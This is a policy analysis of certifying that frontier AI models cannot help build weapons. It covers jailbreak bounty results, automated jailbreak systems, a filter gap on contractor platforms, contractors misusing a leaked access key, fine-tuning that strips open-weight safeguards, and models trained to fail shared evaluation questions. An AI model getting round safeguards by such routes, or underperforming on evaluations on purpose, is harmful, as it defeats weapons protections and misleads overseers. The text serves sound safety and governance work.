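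Account monitoring reviews stored conversations. It can use larger, slower classifiers because no user is waiting for the result, and it can connect requests that look harmless individually. It usually comes too late to stop the first answer, so it is best measured by the share of known misuse it catches and how quickly the company responds. In 2025, Anthropic planned to run its monitors on participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to report jailbreaks. This is a good test because the company knows these participants are trying to get past the safeguards. Anthropic expected to fix many weaknesses within one to ten days by adjusting the classifiers, but thought fundamental ones could take months.

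Monitoring also needs records. For Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days and then deletes it in almost all cases. A weapons project could last for months, so an investigator who became suspicious in the third month usually could not read the conversations from the first.

Some users have a legitimate need for answers that the classifiers block. Anthropic vets them by checking their organization, their compliance with its policies and their information security. A developer can test its vetting by sending in fake applicants. But vetting doesn't help if someone else gets hold of a vetted customer's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who used a company's stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

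The last layer protects the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, from theft. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the other protections. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, criticizes Anthropic for treating theft by nation-states as beyond the scope of its security standard. That exclusion is hard to reconcile with the company's own worry about state weapons programs. An accurate safeguards certificate for novel weapons would have to exclude states explicitly, which would leave out some of the actors best able to use the model's help.

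### How much effort it takes to get through

Anthropic ran a public challenge in which people tried to get past an early version of its classifiers and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that 339 people succeeded on the first question, but only four succeeded on all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50.

Whether the classifiers failed four times or 339 times depends on the threat model. Anthropic assumes that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it concentrates on universal jailbreaks. It acknowledges that its protection is weaker when a little guidance is enough. Mowshowitz objects that an attacker may be stuck on only one or two steps, in which case a single conversation could make a large difference. He is probably right about trained people, who can already do most of the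 work, so 339 is the more relevant number for them.

Getting past the filters also tended to make the answers worse. Across the eight questions, successful answers averaged about 4.8 on the graders' checklists, compared with 7.0 for a model without safeguards. Part of this difference comes from the contest's rules, because participants moved on as soon as they reached a passing score. On one question, their answers scored slightly higher than those of the model without safeguards.

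In an earlier study, 405 invited participants spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak that produced answers about as detailed as an unguarded model's. If people discover such jailbreaks at a steady rate, finding none in 3,000 hours gives 95% confidence that the rate is below about one per 1,000 hours (3/3,000). Hobbyists around the world could easily spend 10,000 hours a year searching, so the result is compatible with up to about ten discoveries a year. Once a discoverer publishes a jailbreak, everyone has access to it.

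A developer can't base a certificate on such results if they come from a different filter. The classifiers that Anthropic deployed in 2025 were smaller than those in the public challenge and had a lower target for false positives, so the company warned that they might be easier to beat. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours, but the bounty tested its cybersecurity classifiers, not the biological ones.

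Hours of human effort are also becoming a poor measure of how strong safeguards are. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* compares an automated attack system with the people who took part in bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. Across 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

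Anthropic can use this system to find and repair weaknesses before attackers do. But the result also means that when human testers in a bounty program report few weaknesses, a developer can no longer cite that as evidence that its filters are hard to beat. Mowshowitz concludes from the August 2026 Risk Report that the UK's AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. Anthropic says in the roadmap that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers", but a certificate with a numerical limit would have to give that assurance.

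### The safeguards argument as a safety case

To turn these measurements into a safety case, a developer has to support five claims:

1. The threat model covers the main ways in which someone could use the model to make a weapon.
2. The developer knows every route to the model, including public accounts, vetted accounts, staff, contractors, stolen credentials and stolen weights.
3. On each route, the layers stop nearly all attempts to get dangerous help.
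4. If someone finds a way through, the developer notices and closes it before many people can use it.
5. The expected harm from the remaining attempts is below a limit that the developer set in advance.

Anthropic's 2025 argument is similar but doesn't put a number on the fifth claim. The company judged that nobody could quantify the risk from solid real-world statistics, so it interpreted its own standard as a duty to identify the most likely paths to harm and put "significant obstacles" in them. It measured harm against a world in which attackers had only the tools of 2023, which keeps the baseline from rising with each new release. But "significant" is as vague as "material" in the statutes, so a reader can't tell how many successful attempts would prove the claim wrong.

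An invented example shows what a numerical claim would involve. People make 1,000 serious attempts a year to get weapons help from a model. The classifiers miss 2% of them, and monitoring stops three quarters of those before the user has learned enough to matter:

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 5

If the model's full help adds two percentage points to an attacker's chance of success, the five attempts that get through each year would lead to 0.1 additional attacks a year, or one a decade. Without safeguards, the model would add 20 a year.

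An attempt here has to mean one person's whole effort, not one request. If each request had an independent 2% chance of getting past the safeguards and every user made 50 requests, about 64% of users would succeed at least once (1 − 0.98^50).

The multiplication also hides an assumption. The correct formula is:

P(both layers fail) = P(classifiers fail) × P(monitoring fails, given that the classifiers failed)

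A developer may know only how often monitoring misses misuse in general. That rate probably understates how often monitoring misses attempts that have already passed the classifiers, because the people behind those attempts are the best at looking innocent. Suppose ten of the 20 attempts that pass the classifiers each year do so because they resemble vaccine research, and the monitors miss them for the same reason. Monitoring still stops three quarters of the other ten, so 12.5 attempts a year get through instead of five. If the monitors miss everything the classifiers miss, all 20 get through.

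A route that avoids both layers does even more damage. If a share *f* of attempts uses it, the number that get through is:

1,000 × [f + (1 − f) × 0.005]

The total doubles to about ten when *f* is 0.5%, or one attempt in 200, and reaches 35 when *f* is 3%. Making the classifiers twice as accurate would barely change that last figure, so the developer would do better to look for unguarded routes.

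### Eleven months without the filters

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced classifiers to block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 Risk Report, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the details.

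The cause was a flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations to reviewers. Because the classifiers and the monitoring failed together, their separate success rates had no bearing on the result. Nobody could find the dangerous conversations afterwards without going back to the raw transcripts.

Outside vendors screened the contractors, and many of these vendors had no process that could stop even a CB-1 attacker, someone with only basic technical training. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with a vendor, for example as a red-teamer. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. They averaged about 2,700 exchanges each, far more than the dozens Anthropic thinks a novice would need.

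To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have had either a good or a bad purpose, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

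That conclusion is plausible, but the review was least thorough for transcripts that looked like red-teaming, which is where an attacker would most likely have hidden. Someone who took a red-teaming job to misuse the model would have produced transcripts like these. If the 30 came from the 378 flagged transcripts and none showed misuse, up to about 34 of the 378 could still have involved misuse, at 95% confidence. Short conversations are also only partly reassuring, since a patient person can spread a project over many of them.

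The discovery raised Anthropic's estimate of its past risk. In February 2026, Anthropic had rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". That assessment did not consider the feedback platforms, and the company now rates the February risk as low. The mistake was in the second claim of the safety case, the list of routes. A certificate signed in February could have reported the classifiers' performance accurately and still understated the risk.

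The Next Web also describes a second failure on the same platforms. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key and use models outside their assigned work. This route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models, without the blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but its own monitoring had missed it.

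Anthropic concluded from the eleven-month gap that other similar problems were now more likely to exist. If someone told Mowshowitz they had got around the classifiers, he would assume there was a good chance that they had used a route the classifiers didn't cover, rather than a jailbreak. A developer should therefore send test requests through every route to its model, including internal ones, and confirm that the filters respond. This costs far less than a bug bounty and would probably have exposed the flag within days.

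### One model in several deployments

A safeguards certificate has to name a deployment because one model can be offered in several ways. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are the same model, which Anthropic planned to offer in three ways when it launched them in June 2026.

| Deployment | Users | Biology and chemistry safeguards | Cybersecurity safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | The general public | On | On |
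| Mythos 5 for cybersecurity | Vetted defenders and infrastructure companies | On | Off |
| Mythos 5 for biology | A small number of vetted researchers | Off | On |

An argument that the model is unable to help would apply equally to all three deployments, but the argument from safeguards differs between them. For Fable 5 it depends mainly on the classifiers, while for the biology deployment it depends on whether Anthropic chose trustworthy researchers and whether those researchers protect their accounts. A certificate for "the model" could therefore be true of the first deployment and false of the third.

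The certificate also has to cover any model that answers a blocked request. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a restricted biology question, Fable 5 passes it to a less capable model instead of refusing. That model was at first Opus 4.8 and later Opus 5. Since Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, the fallback removes only the help that Fable 5 could give beyond what Opus 5 can. Opus 5 therefore needs its own effective safeguards against helping with known weapons.

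A deployment includes its filters, so it can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier two months after launch, and a certificate based on tests of the old classifier would have expired then.

### What the filters cost biologists

pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a backlash from AI researchers when they learned that Fable 5 would send questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to an older model. Anthropic was promoting the same abilities it was withholding, saying that Mythos 5 had made parts of its protein experts' drug design work about ten times faster and that nine of 14 protein targets had yielded strong candidates. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports further results from Mythos and Opus models but acknowledges that the company's most capable model still blocked life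 science research.

When dangerous requests are rare, it is hard to block most of them without also blocking many more harmless ones. If 100 of a million biology requests are dangerous, a filter that catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones will stop 95 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Even with these low error rates, more than 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless.

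On August 7, 2026, Anthropic narrowed the filters. It rewrote the rules that define restricted content, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Requests for Fable 5 to interpret a laboratory result or explain a symptom became much less likely to trigger a fallback, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted, so the model was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

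The 85% figure measures the benefit to users but not the effect on safety. Anthropic describes two simultaneous changes. The classifier became better at telling harmless requests from risky ones, which can reduce both the harmless requests it blocks and the dangerous ones it misses. Anthropic also shrank the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests it blocks as a precaution, which makes it easier for a disguised request to get through. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research (research that could serve good or bad ends). A certificate would need the share of dangerous requests the classifier missed before and after the changes.

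In August, Anthropic still limited biologists and chemists to its Opus models, but it had enrolled the first participants in an access program for Mythos-class models that it was developing with the US government. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes how, by September, its trusted access programs offered Mythos 5.1 for life science work. The restrictions therefore most affect scientists outside these programs, including those at small or unfamiliar institutions that may find it harder to prove they are legitimate.

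### Detecting misuse and judging intent

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, Anthropic found no misuse involving Fable or Mythos-class models. This is only mildly encouraging because Fable 5 had been available only since June and had blocked almost all biology requests for most of that time, so there had been little opportunity to misuse it for biology.

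A list of detected cases also can't reveal how many the company missed. One way to estimate this is to run two detection methods separately and compare their results. Suppose one finds 20 cases, the other finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. The first method caught two thirds of the cases that the second found, so if it catches two thirds of all cases, the total is about:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The two methods together found 25 different cases, which suggests that they missed five. If both tend to miss the same well-disguised requests, as the classifiers and monitors did in the earlier example, the true number missed is higher.

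Even a request that Anthropic catches can be hard to judge. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons* (2026) describes a user who asked Claude to help write a grant application for research on the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus. The research would have altered the virus to study how it could spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's systems blocked the request. The company acknowledged that such work could lead to better vaccines and treatments but could also make the virus more dangerous.

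The case may have been a success for the safeguards or a false positive. Someone applying for a grant plans to show the work to a funder, which is more typical of a virologist than a terrorist. Much legitimate research looks alarming out of context. For example, Anthropic points out that scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom.

Anthropic could once avoid many of these judgments. According to WDBO, the company said in the same misuse report that its 2025 models were well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, so their filters mostly targeted novices trying to recreate known weapons. Anthropic can't give that assurance for its current models, so it now restricts a wide range of dual-use work. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said it was uncomfortable for companies to make such value judgments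 for society without democratic oversight.

Better classifiers can solve only part of this problem, because a filter that reads only the text has to treat identical requests alike. The developer needs to know who is asking, so vetted access is a better tool for advanced biology than more precise filters. Vetting works best against lone attackers, who can't easily fake a laboratory, an employer and a publication record, and less well against a state weapons program, which can supply all three.

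## What the certificate covers after release

A certificate that is accurate when signed can be false a few months later, because the model may have changed since it was tested with the tools and safeguards it had then. The June 2024 version of SB 1047, as summarized by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, used the term "post-training modification" for most of what can change. The term meant any change to a model's capabilities, including further training (fine-tuning), access to new tools or data, the removal of safeguards, and combination with other software.

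Users can also get more out of a model without changing it. Reflection gave its open-weight Beam model three tries at each of ten tasks that involved getting DNA sequences past safety screening. The average score was 27.9%, but the best try at each task averaged 51.6%. Someone who learned to recognize the best try would nearly double the average score.

A company that trains a released model on its own documents could accidentally weaken a built-in safeguard. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that training a model on unrelated, harmless text quickly undid one kind of safeguard against dangerous biology questions.

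### Why open-weight models need different evidence

A developer that hosts its own model makes most of these changes itself and can test them first. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control at release. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with their safeguards deliberately removed are already available online.

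Such a developer therefore has to show that its model could not help with a weapon even after other people modified it. The March 2024 version of SB 1047 required this, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

The UK AI Security Institute points out that auditors can't assess the risks from modifying a model if they can only send it questions and read its answers. They need full access to the model so that they can alter it as an attacker would.

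### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it estimated how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who lacked the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained copies of the model further to stop refusing requests and to become better at biology, and they let the copies search the web.

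On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the ordinary model scored zero because it always refused. The modified model beat the human experts, who scored about 20%. A certificate that gave only the ordinary model's score would have been accurate, but useless for judging what the model could do once modified.

The modified model was worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. It also scored lower than a version of OpenAI's o3 without safeguards on all but one of the company's biology tests, and on that one it was one point ahead. In tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3, which OpenAI had already placed below its High threshold. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the results and concluded that the modified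 model had not reached High either.

This is the right kind of test for an open-weight certificate, because it measures the model an attacker could make. But the conclusion depends on whether OpenAI was right about o3, which had outperformed most virology experts on troubleshooting questions. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their training data was limited, that attackers could use better software, and that extensive training on the biology OpenAI had filtered out might make the model more capable. Their result estimates what one skilled team could achieve in 2025, but an attacker can wait for better techniques.

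OpenAI also asked whether the release would add much to what other open-weight models offered. On most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not give the Chinese models in the comparison the same extra training, so they probably understated what those models could do and overstated the modified model's lead. This makes the comparison a cautious test of the claim that the release adds little.

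### Keeping the knowledge out of the model

A developer can also try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues trained several small models, with 6.9 billion parameters each, from scratch. For some of them, automatic filters first removed documents that might concern dual-use biology. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents, and filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The filtered models did much worse on questions related to biological threats, but the researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

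Researchers trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the subjects that had been filtered out. The models substantially resisted relearning those subjects, whereas other researchers had usually needed only several hundred steps to undo safeguards added after training.

This is encouraging, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run it could afford to run it for longer. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing time, since the public dataset and benchmark they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

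Filtering also failed to stop the models from doing well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find the passage doesn't need the model much. That is reasonable for a single fact, but less so for a model that can combine twenty papers into a procedure. None of the defenses the researchers tested withstood further training combined with supplied documents.

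OpenAI's results were less promising. It roughly halved several biology datasets when training gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. The remaining half may have been enough to learn from, in which case stricter filtering could work, or a large model may be able to reconstruct much of the missing knowledge from general science. *Deep Ignorance* doesn't show which explanation is right because its models were small, and its multiple-choice tests measured knowledge, not the ability to guide someone through a project. For now, filtering is a good reason to expect a model to pass a worst-case test, but it can't replace the test.

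### What developers have tested in 2026

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, adopted OpenAI's approach for its open-weight Inkling models. According to its *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company did not regard refusals as a lasting safeguard, so it adversarially fine-tuned variants of the models. Outside testers also examined the models, including for help with CBRN weapons, and found no capabilities that would meaningfully increase risk beyond what existing open-weight models allowed.

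In November, Reflection published the broadest recent comparison with Chinese models. It ran 13 open-weight models on SecureBio's tests.

| Test | Expert reference score | Beam | Best Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 31% | 61% | 60.7% (GLM-5.2) |
| Virology troubleshooting, text only | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
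| Advanced biology research problems | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

All 13 models beat the expert reference on the pathogen test, where the lowest score was 48.3%, so none of their developers could use that test to argue that its model lacks the ability.

Reflection also sent the models 398 high-risk biology requests that they should have refused. Beam refused 64.6% of the time, while none of the Chinese models refused more than 35.9% of the time. An attacker would often not need to modify the Chinese models.

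Reflection rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", meaning that Beam makes no material difference compared with similar open-weight models. But Reflection tested Beam with its refusals in place, and its biological assessment includes no scores for a copy trained for weapons work. Reflection also concluded that neither Beam nor Kimi K3 materially helps novices, although its trial had no group working without a model. A certificate under SB 1047 would have needed stronger evidence on both points.

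These releases also show how the baseline shifts. OpenAI justified gpt-oss partly by comparing it with earlier open models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) then justified the open release of a coding model partly on the grounds that it scored no higher than gpt-oss and two other models on chemical and biological tests. Reflection compared Beam with gpt-oss, Inkling and the latest Chinese models. OpenAI researchers had warned about such a series of releases in 2025 and urged developers to consider absolute risk as well as risk relative to existing models.

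### Who answers for a modified model

Lawmakers have to decide whether the original developer of an open-weight model is still responsible if someone else makes it dangerous. The June version of SB 1047 divided responsibility according to the computing power used for fine-tuning. A copy of a covered model counted as a "derivative" if it was unmodified, modified without fine-tuning, or fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. The original developer's safety protocol had to cover derivatives. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with more operations than that created a new covered model and took on a developer's duties.

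The cut-off was very high. Researchers often estimate training computation as six operations per active parameter per token, which gives:

the attack in *Deep Ignorance*: 6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10^19

Beam's pretraining: 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

The attack used less than a millionth of the computing power needed to make the attacker a new developer. Even Beam's entire pretraining, the main part of its training, used only about a ninth of that amount. The original developer would therefore have remained responsible for almost every modified version of a covered model.

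Holding the original developer responsible makes sense for malicious changes. A terrorist who fine-tunes a model won't file a safety protocol, so only the original developer can do anything useful beforehand. It makes less sense when a company extensively retrains a model and sells the result, since that company knows best what it changed. A better rule would hold the original developer responsible for changes that an attacker could plausibly afford, and any business that distributes a modified model responsible for its own changes, however little computing power they took.

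The July text of the US House's FRONTIER Act has no such cut-off. It counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning that a developer applies to an existing model. On one reading, a small company that slightly adapts a large open-weight model would become a frontier developer. The bill should make clear whether its drafters intended this.

### When the certificate should end

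The June version of SB 1047 required a developer to make compliance filings every year for as long as the model, or any derivatives the developer controlled, remained in use or available. A year is a long time for a frontier model. A developer could also argue that its filings should stop once it had taken down its own copy, even if thousands of other copies were still in circulation.

The FRONTIER Act would require a new public report whenever a developer deploys a model with a "substantial modification". The bill defines this as a significant change in how the model is deployed that makes a new risk assessment necessary. Its examples are the release of model weights, a new fine-tuning option and a new feature. The definition is nearly circular, because a change requires a new report on risk only if it already requires a new risk assessment. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to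 write clearer criteria.

This trigger covers what the developer does, but it doesn't clearly cover someone else's modification of the model or the discovery of a better way to use it. The bill partly fills this gap for the largest companies, whose outside assessors would report at least every six months, and within seven days of determining that new information, emergent capabilities or changes to a model had undermined an earlier finding. These rules apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so they would not cover many open-weight developers.

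Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including unauthorized access or changes to a model's weights. An open-weight developer has usually authorized everyone to download and change the weights. A dangerous modified version might therefore not count as an incident until someone had used it to cause harm.

A certificate should combine these triggers and treat its two possible grounds separately:

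| Event | Claim based on safeguards | Claim based on inability |
|---|---|---|
| Six months pass | Ends | Ends |
| The developer retrains the model or gives it new tools | Ends | Ends |
| The developer changes its filters or who has access | Ends | Continues |
| Someone shows that the model can give more help than certified | Ends if the help gets past the safeguards | Ends |
| Someone steals the weights, or the developer releases them | Ends | Continues only if the tests covered modified copies |
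| Someone uses the model in a serious attempt to make a weapon | Suspended pending review | Suspended pending review |

The developer could agree in advance on a short set of tests to avoid a full renewal after every minor update. If the updated system did no worse on them, the certificate would remain valid until its normal expiry date. An honest developer that discovers a problem later should get protection like SB 1047's rule on good-faith errors, with the deadline running from the discovery rather than the end of training.

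### A lapsed certificate for a released model

When a hosted model's certificate ends, the developer can restrict the model or take it offline until it has new evidence. For an open-weight model, the developer can stop distributing the weights, ask websites to remove copies and warn the government, but it can't recall the copies people already have.

Suppose there is a 5% chance in any six-month period that someone will find a modification that takes a model past its certified limit. Over three years, the chance that this happens at least once is:

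1 − 0.95^6 ≈ 26%

The developer of a hosted model can end most of the danger by acting once it learns of a problem, but the danger from an open-weight model can continue for as long as anyone keeps a copy. The first certificate for an open-weight model therefore has to cover the model's useful life, even if the certificate expires sooner, so the developer needs a larger safety margin at release.

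Government action would also have limits under the FRONTIER Act. The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order against a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order would normally extend to modified versions and to later models trained substantially on the model's outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted together with them, so it would not apply to a stranger who had downloaded the model independently. Copies would also be difficult to find. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that hidden marks in a model's weights could help trace them, but warns that people can weaken or remove these marks by altering the model.

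### Whether this would ban open release

One objection to a rule that counts strangers' modifications is that it amounts to a ban on open release, because no developer can rule out everything that strangers might do to its model over several years. The March version of SB 1047 partly supports this objection. It required a developer that relied on safeguards to keep re-evaluating them, as reasonably necessary to ensure that users could not remove or bypass them, and an open-weight developer could hardly do so. A finding of inability was therefore the only practical route to open release.

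That route was still open, however. The bill required developers only to "reasonably exclude" a danger, not to rule out every possible modification. OpenAI's test shows that a developer can assume a capable attacker with a realistic budget, measure what that attacker could achieve and still decide to release the model. A certificate could state the attacker's budget and the period the certificate covers, so the developer's task would be difficult but finite.

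The objection is more convincing for the strongest open-weight models of 2026. They score far above the expert reference on pathogen questions, and no one has published a large laboratory trial with a modified copy of one. An honest developer probably couldn't sign a certificate of inability for such a model today. A law that required the certificate for release would block these models, which would harm the researchers who inspect them and the companies that build on them. It would also do little to stop an attacker who could download GLM-5.2 instead.

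But this argument is about what should happen to models without a certificate, and it doesn't justify a weaker certificate. A government could allow an uncertified release because similar models are already available, but it should state that reason openly and not let the developer certify that the model can't help with weapons of mass destruction. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no common standard for such decisions in the European Union, the United States, China or the United Kingdom, and proposes tiers of openness that depend on a rigorous risk assessment. Under such a system, a developer could first host its model and give vetted researchers enough access to modify it, then release the weights only if the researchers' worst-case results stayed below the limit.

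## Who checks the certificate and what follows if it is false

A developer signs a certificate of non-facilitation about its own product, usually while waiting to sell it. How far others can trust the certificate depends on how likely someone else is to find an error in it and how large the penalty would then be. Both are low under California's current law, which requires no outside audit and fines a large developer at most $1 million per violation.

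### Three kinds of checker

| | The developer | A private assessor | A government body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Complete, including versions without safeguards | Whatever the contract or the law provides | Whatever the agreement or the law provides |
| Classified threat information | Only what the government shares | Only what the government shares | The best of the three |
| Independence | None | Depends on who chooses and pays the assessor | Gains nothing from sales, but answers to politicians |
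| Speed | Can test during training | Weeks or months | Weeks or months, and longer if it lacks staff |
| Who pays | The developer | The developer or donors | Taxpayers |

Classified information matters most for nuclear weapons. Much of what a bomb designer needs to know is secret by law, so a private tester can't write good questions about it or recognize a correct answer. Anthropic therefore worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear arsenal, to test its models' nuclear knowledge. In biology, most of the relevant literature is public, so a private assessor with good virologists is at less of a disadvantage. But the expected harm from a model depends heavily on how many groups are trying to make a biological weapon, and only intelligence agencies have much idea of that number.

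Independent assessors are hard to find in such a small field. Ziosi and colleagues argue in a report that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models. Since working on it, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53. Nothing suggests that these moves affected the report, but an assessor who may later want a job with a developer has a reason to go easy on it. A government can also have a conflict of interest if it owns shares in a developer, because it would profit from the releases it was supposed to check. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* mentions reports that senior Trump administration officials had discussed taking government stakes in major AI companies.

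### The terms a good assessor asks for

SecureBio, which tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before their release, has published the rules it follows. Many come from a standard it developed with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio asks for two versions of a model. It uses one that is as close as possible to the public version to test the safeguards, and another without safety filters or safety training to test the model's underlying abilities.

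SecureBio sometimes charges developers for the cost of testing, but it discloses any funding and never accepts payment that depends on the results. It chooses its own methods and writes its own reports. Developers see a report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavorable findings.

It also keeps some test questions private and compares the model's scores on them with its scores on the questions it shares with the developer. Testers usually do this to catch a model that has memorized the answers. For a certificate of inability, deliberate failure is more worrying, because the developer benefits from a low score. If a model got 20% on the shared questions and 50% on equally difficult private ones, someone might have trained it to fail the shared ones.

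SecureBio can't force a developer to accept these terms. If it gets too little access, it can decline the work or disclose the problem in its report, but the developer can still release the model.

### What METR found in a risk report

In May 2026, METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report. The section argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. This subject is broader than weapons, but the claim had the same form as a certificate of inability. Anthropic gave METR non-public material to help it judge the evidence.

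METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and pointed to its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary of the survey. In its argument, Anthropic also overlooked that a model could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

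A miscounted answer can matter in a small survey. Suppose all 16 people surveyed say no. At 95% confidence, up to 17% of similar people might say yes. If one of the 16 answers is actually missing, the limit rises only to 18%, but it rises to 26% if that person would have said yes.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It drew on evidence that was not in Anthropic's report: its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. In September, the outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 similarly accepted Anthropic's conclusion about novel weapons but not how Anthropic had supported it.

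An outside reader can discover that a claim is true but badly supported, which a regulator would not learn by waiting to see whether anything went wrong. SB 1047 was too lenient because it excused careless findings that happened to be right. A company that gets the right answer from a poor survey may use the same survey for its next model, which could be more dangerous.

METR published two reviews, its original and one that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and recommended that people read the original. Other reviewers should do the same, because if they publish only their opinion of the corrected report, outsiders won't learn how many mistakes the company's own checks missed.

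The review took about three months, and by then Anthropic had tested a stronger model, Mythos Preview. A reviewer who only reads a report also can't find problems that its writers don't know about. The February report did not cover the contractor platforms that lacked biological filters, and an outside reviewer would have needed access to the systems to find them.

### Licensing the assessors

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes a plan to require developers, from January 1, 2028, to obtain a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The Frontier Model Division would have accredited the auditors, under a five-member board with one seat for the AI industry and one for the open-source community. The delay until 2028 would have given an auditing profession time to develop.

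An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from a later date, 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns. Of the three state laws on frontier developers, only Illinois's requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

The most detailed licensing plan is in the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. It would give large developers an annual auditor, who checks whether they followed their own safety framework. Very large developers would also need an independent verification organization, a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough. To get a license, an applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of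 its tests and methods. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to revoke the license on any of six findings:

1. The plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
2. The verifier departs from the plan in a way that seriously weakens its work.
3. A material change compromises its independence from the industry.
4. Models it verified don't achieve acceptable risk mitigation.
5. New technology makes its methods obsolete.
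6. It fails to meet its other duties under the bill's section on verification.

The fourth ground does not apply if the verifier identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and the failure happened because the developer ignored the advice. This gives verifiers a strong reason to document the problems they find. The fifth ground is harsher, because even a careful verifier could lose its license when advances in models make its tests obsolete. It would be better to give the verifier a short deadline to replace the tests, since revoking its license could leave several developers without a verifier at once.

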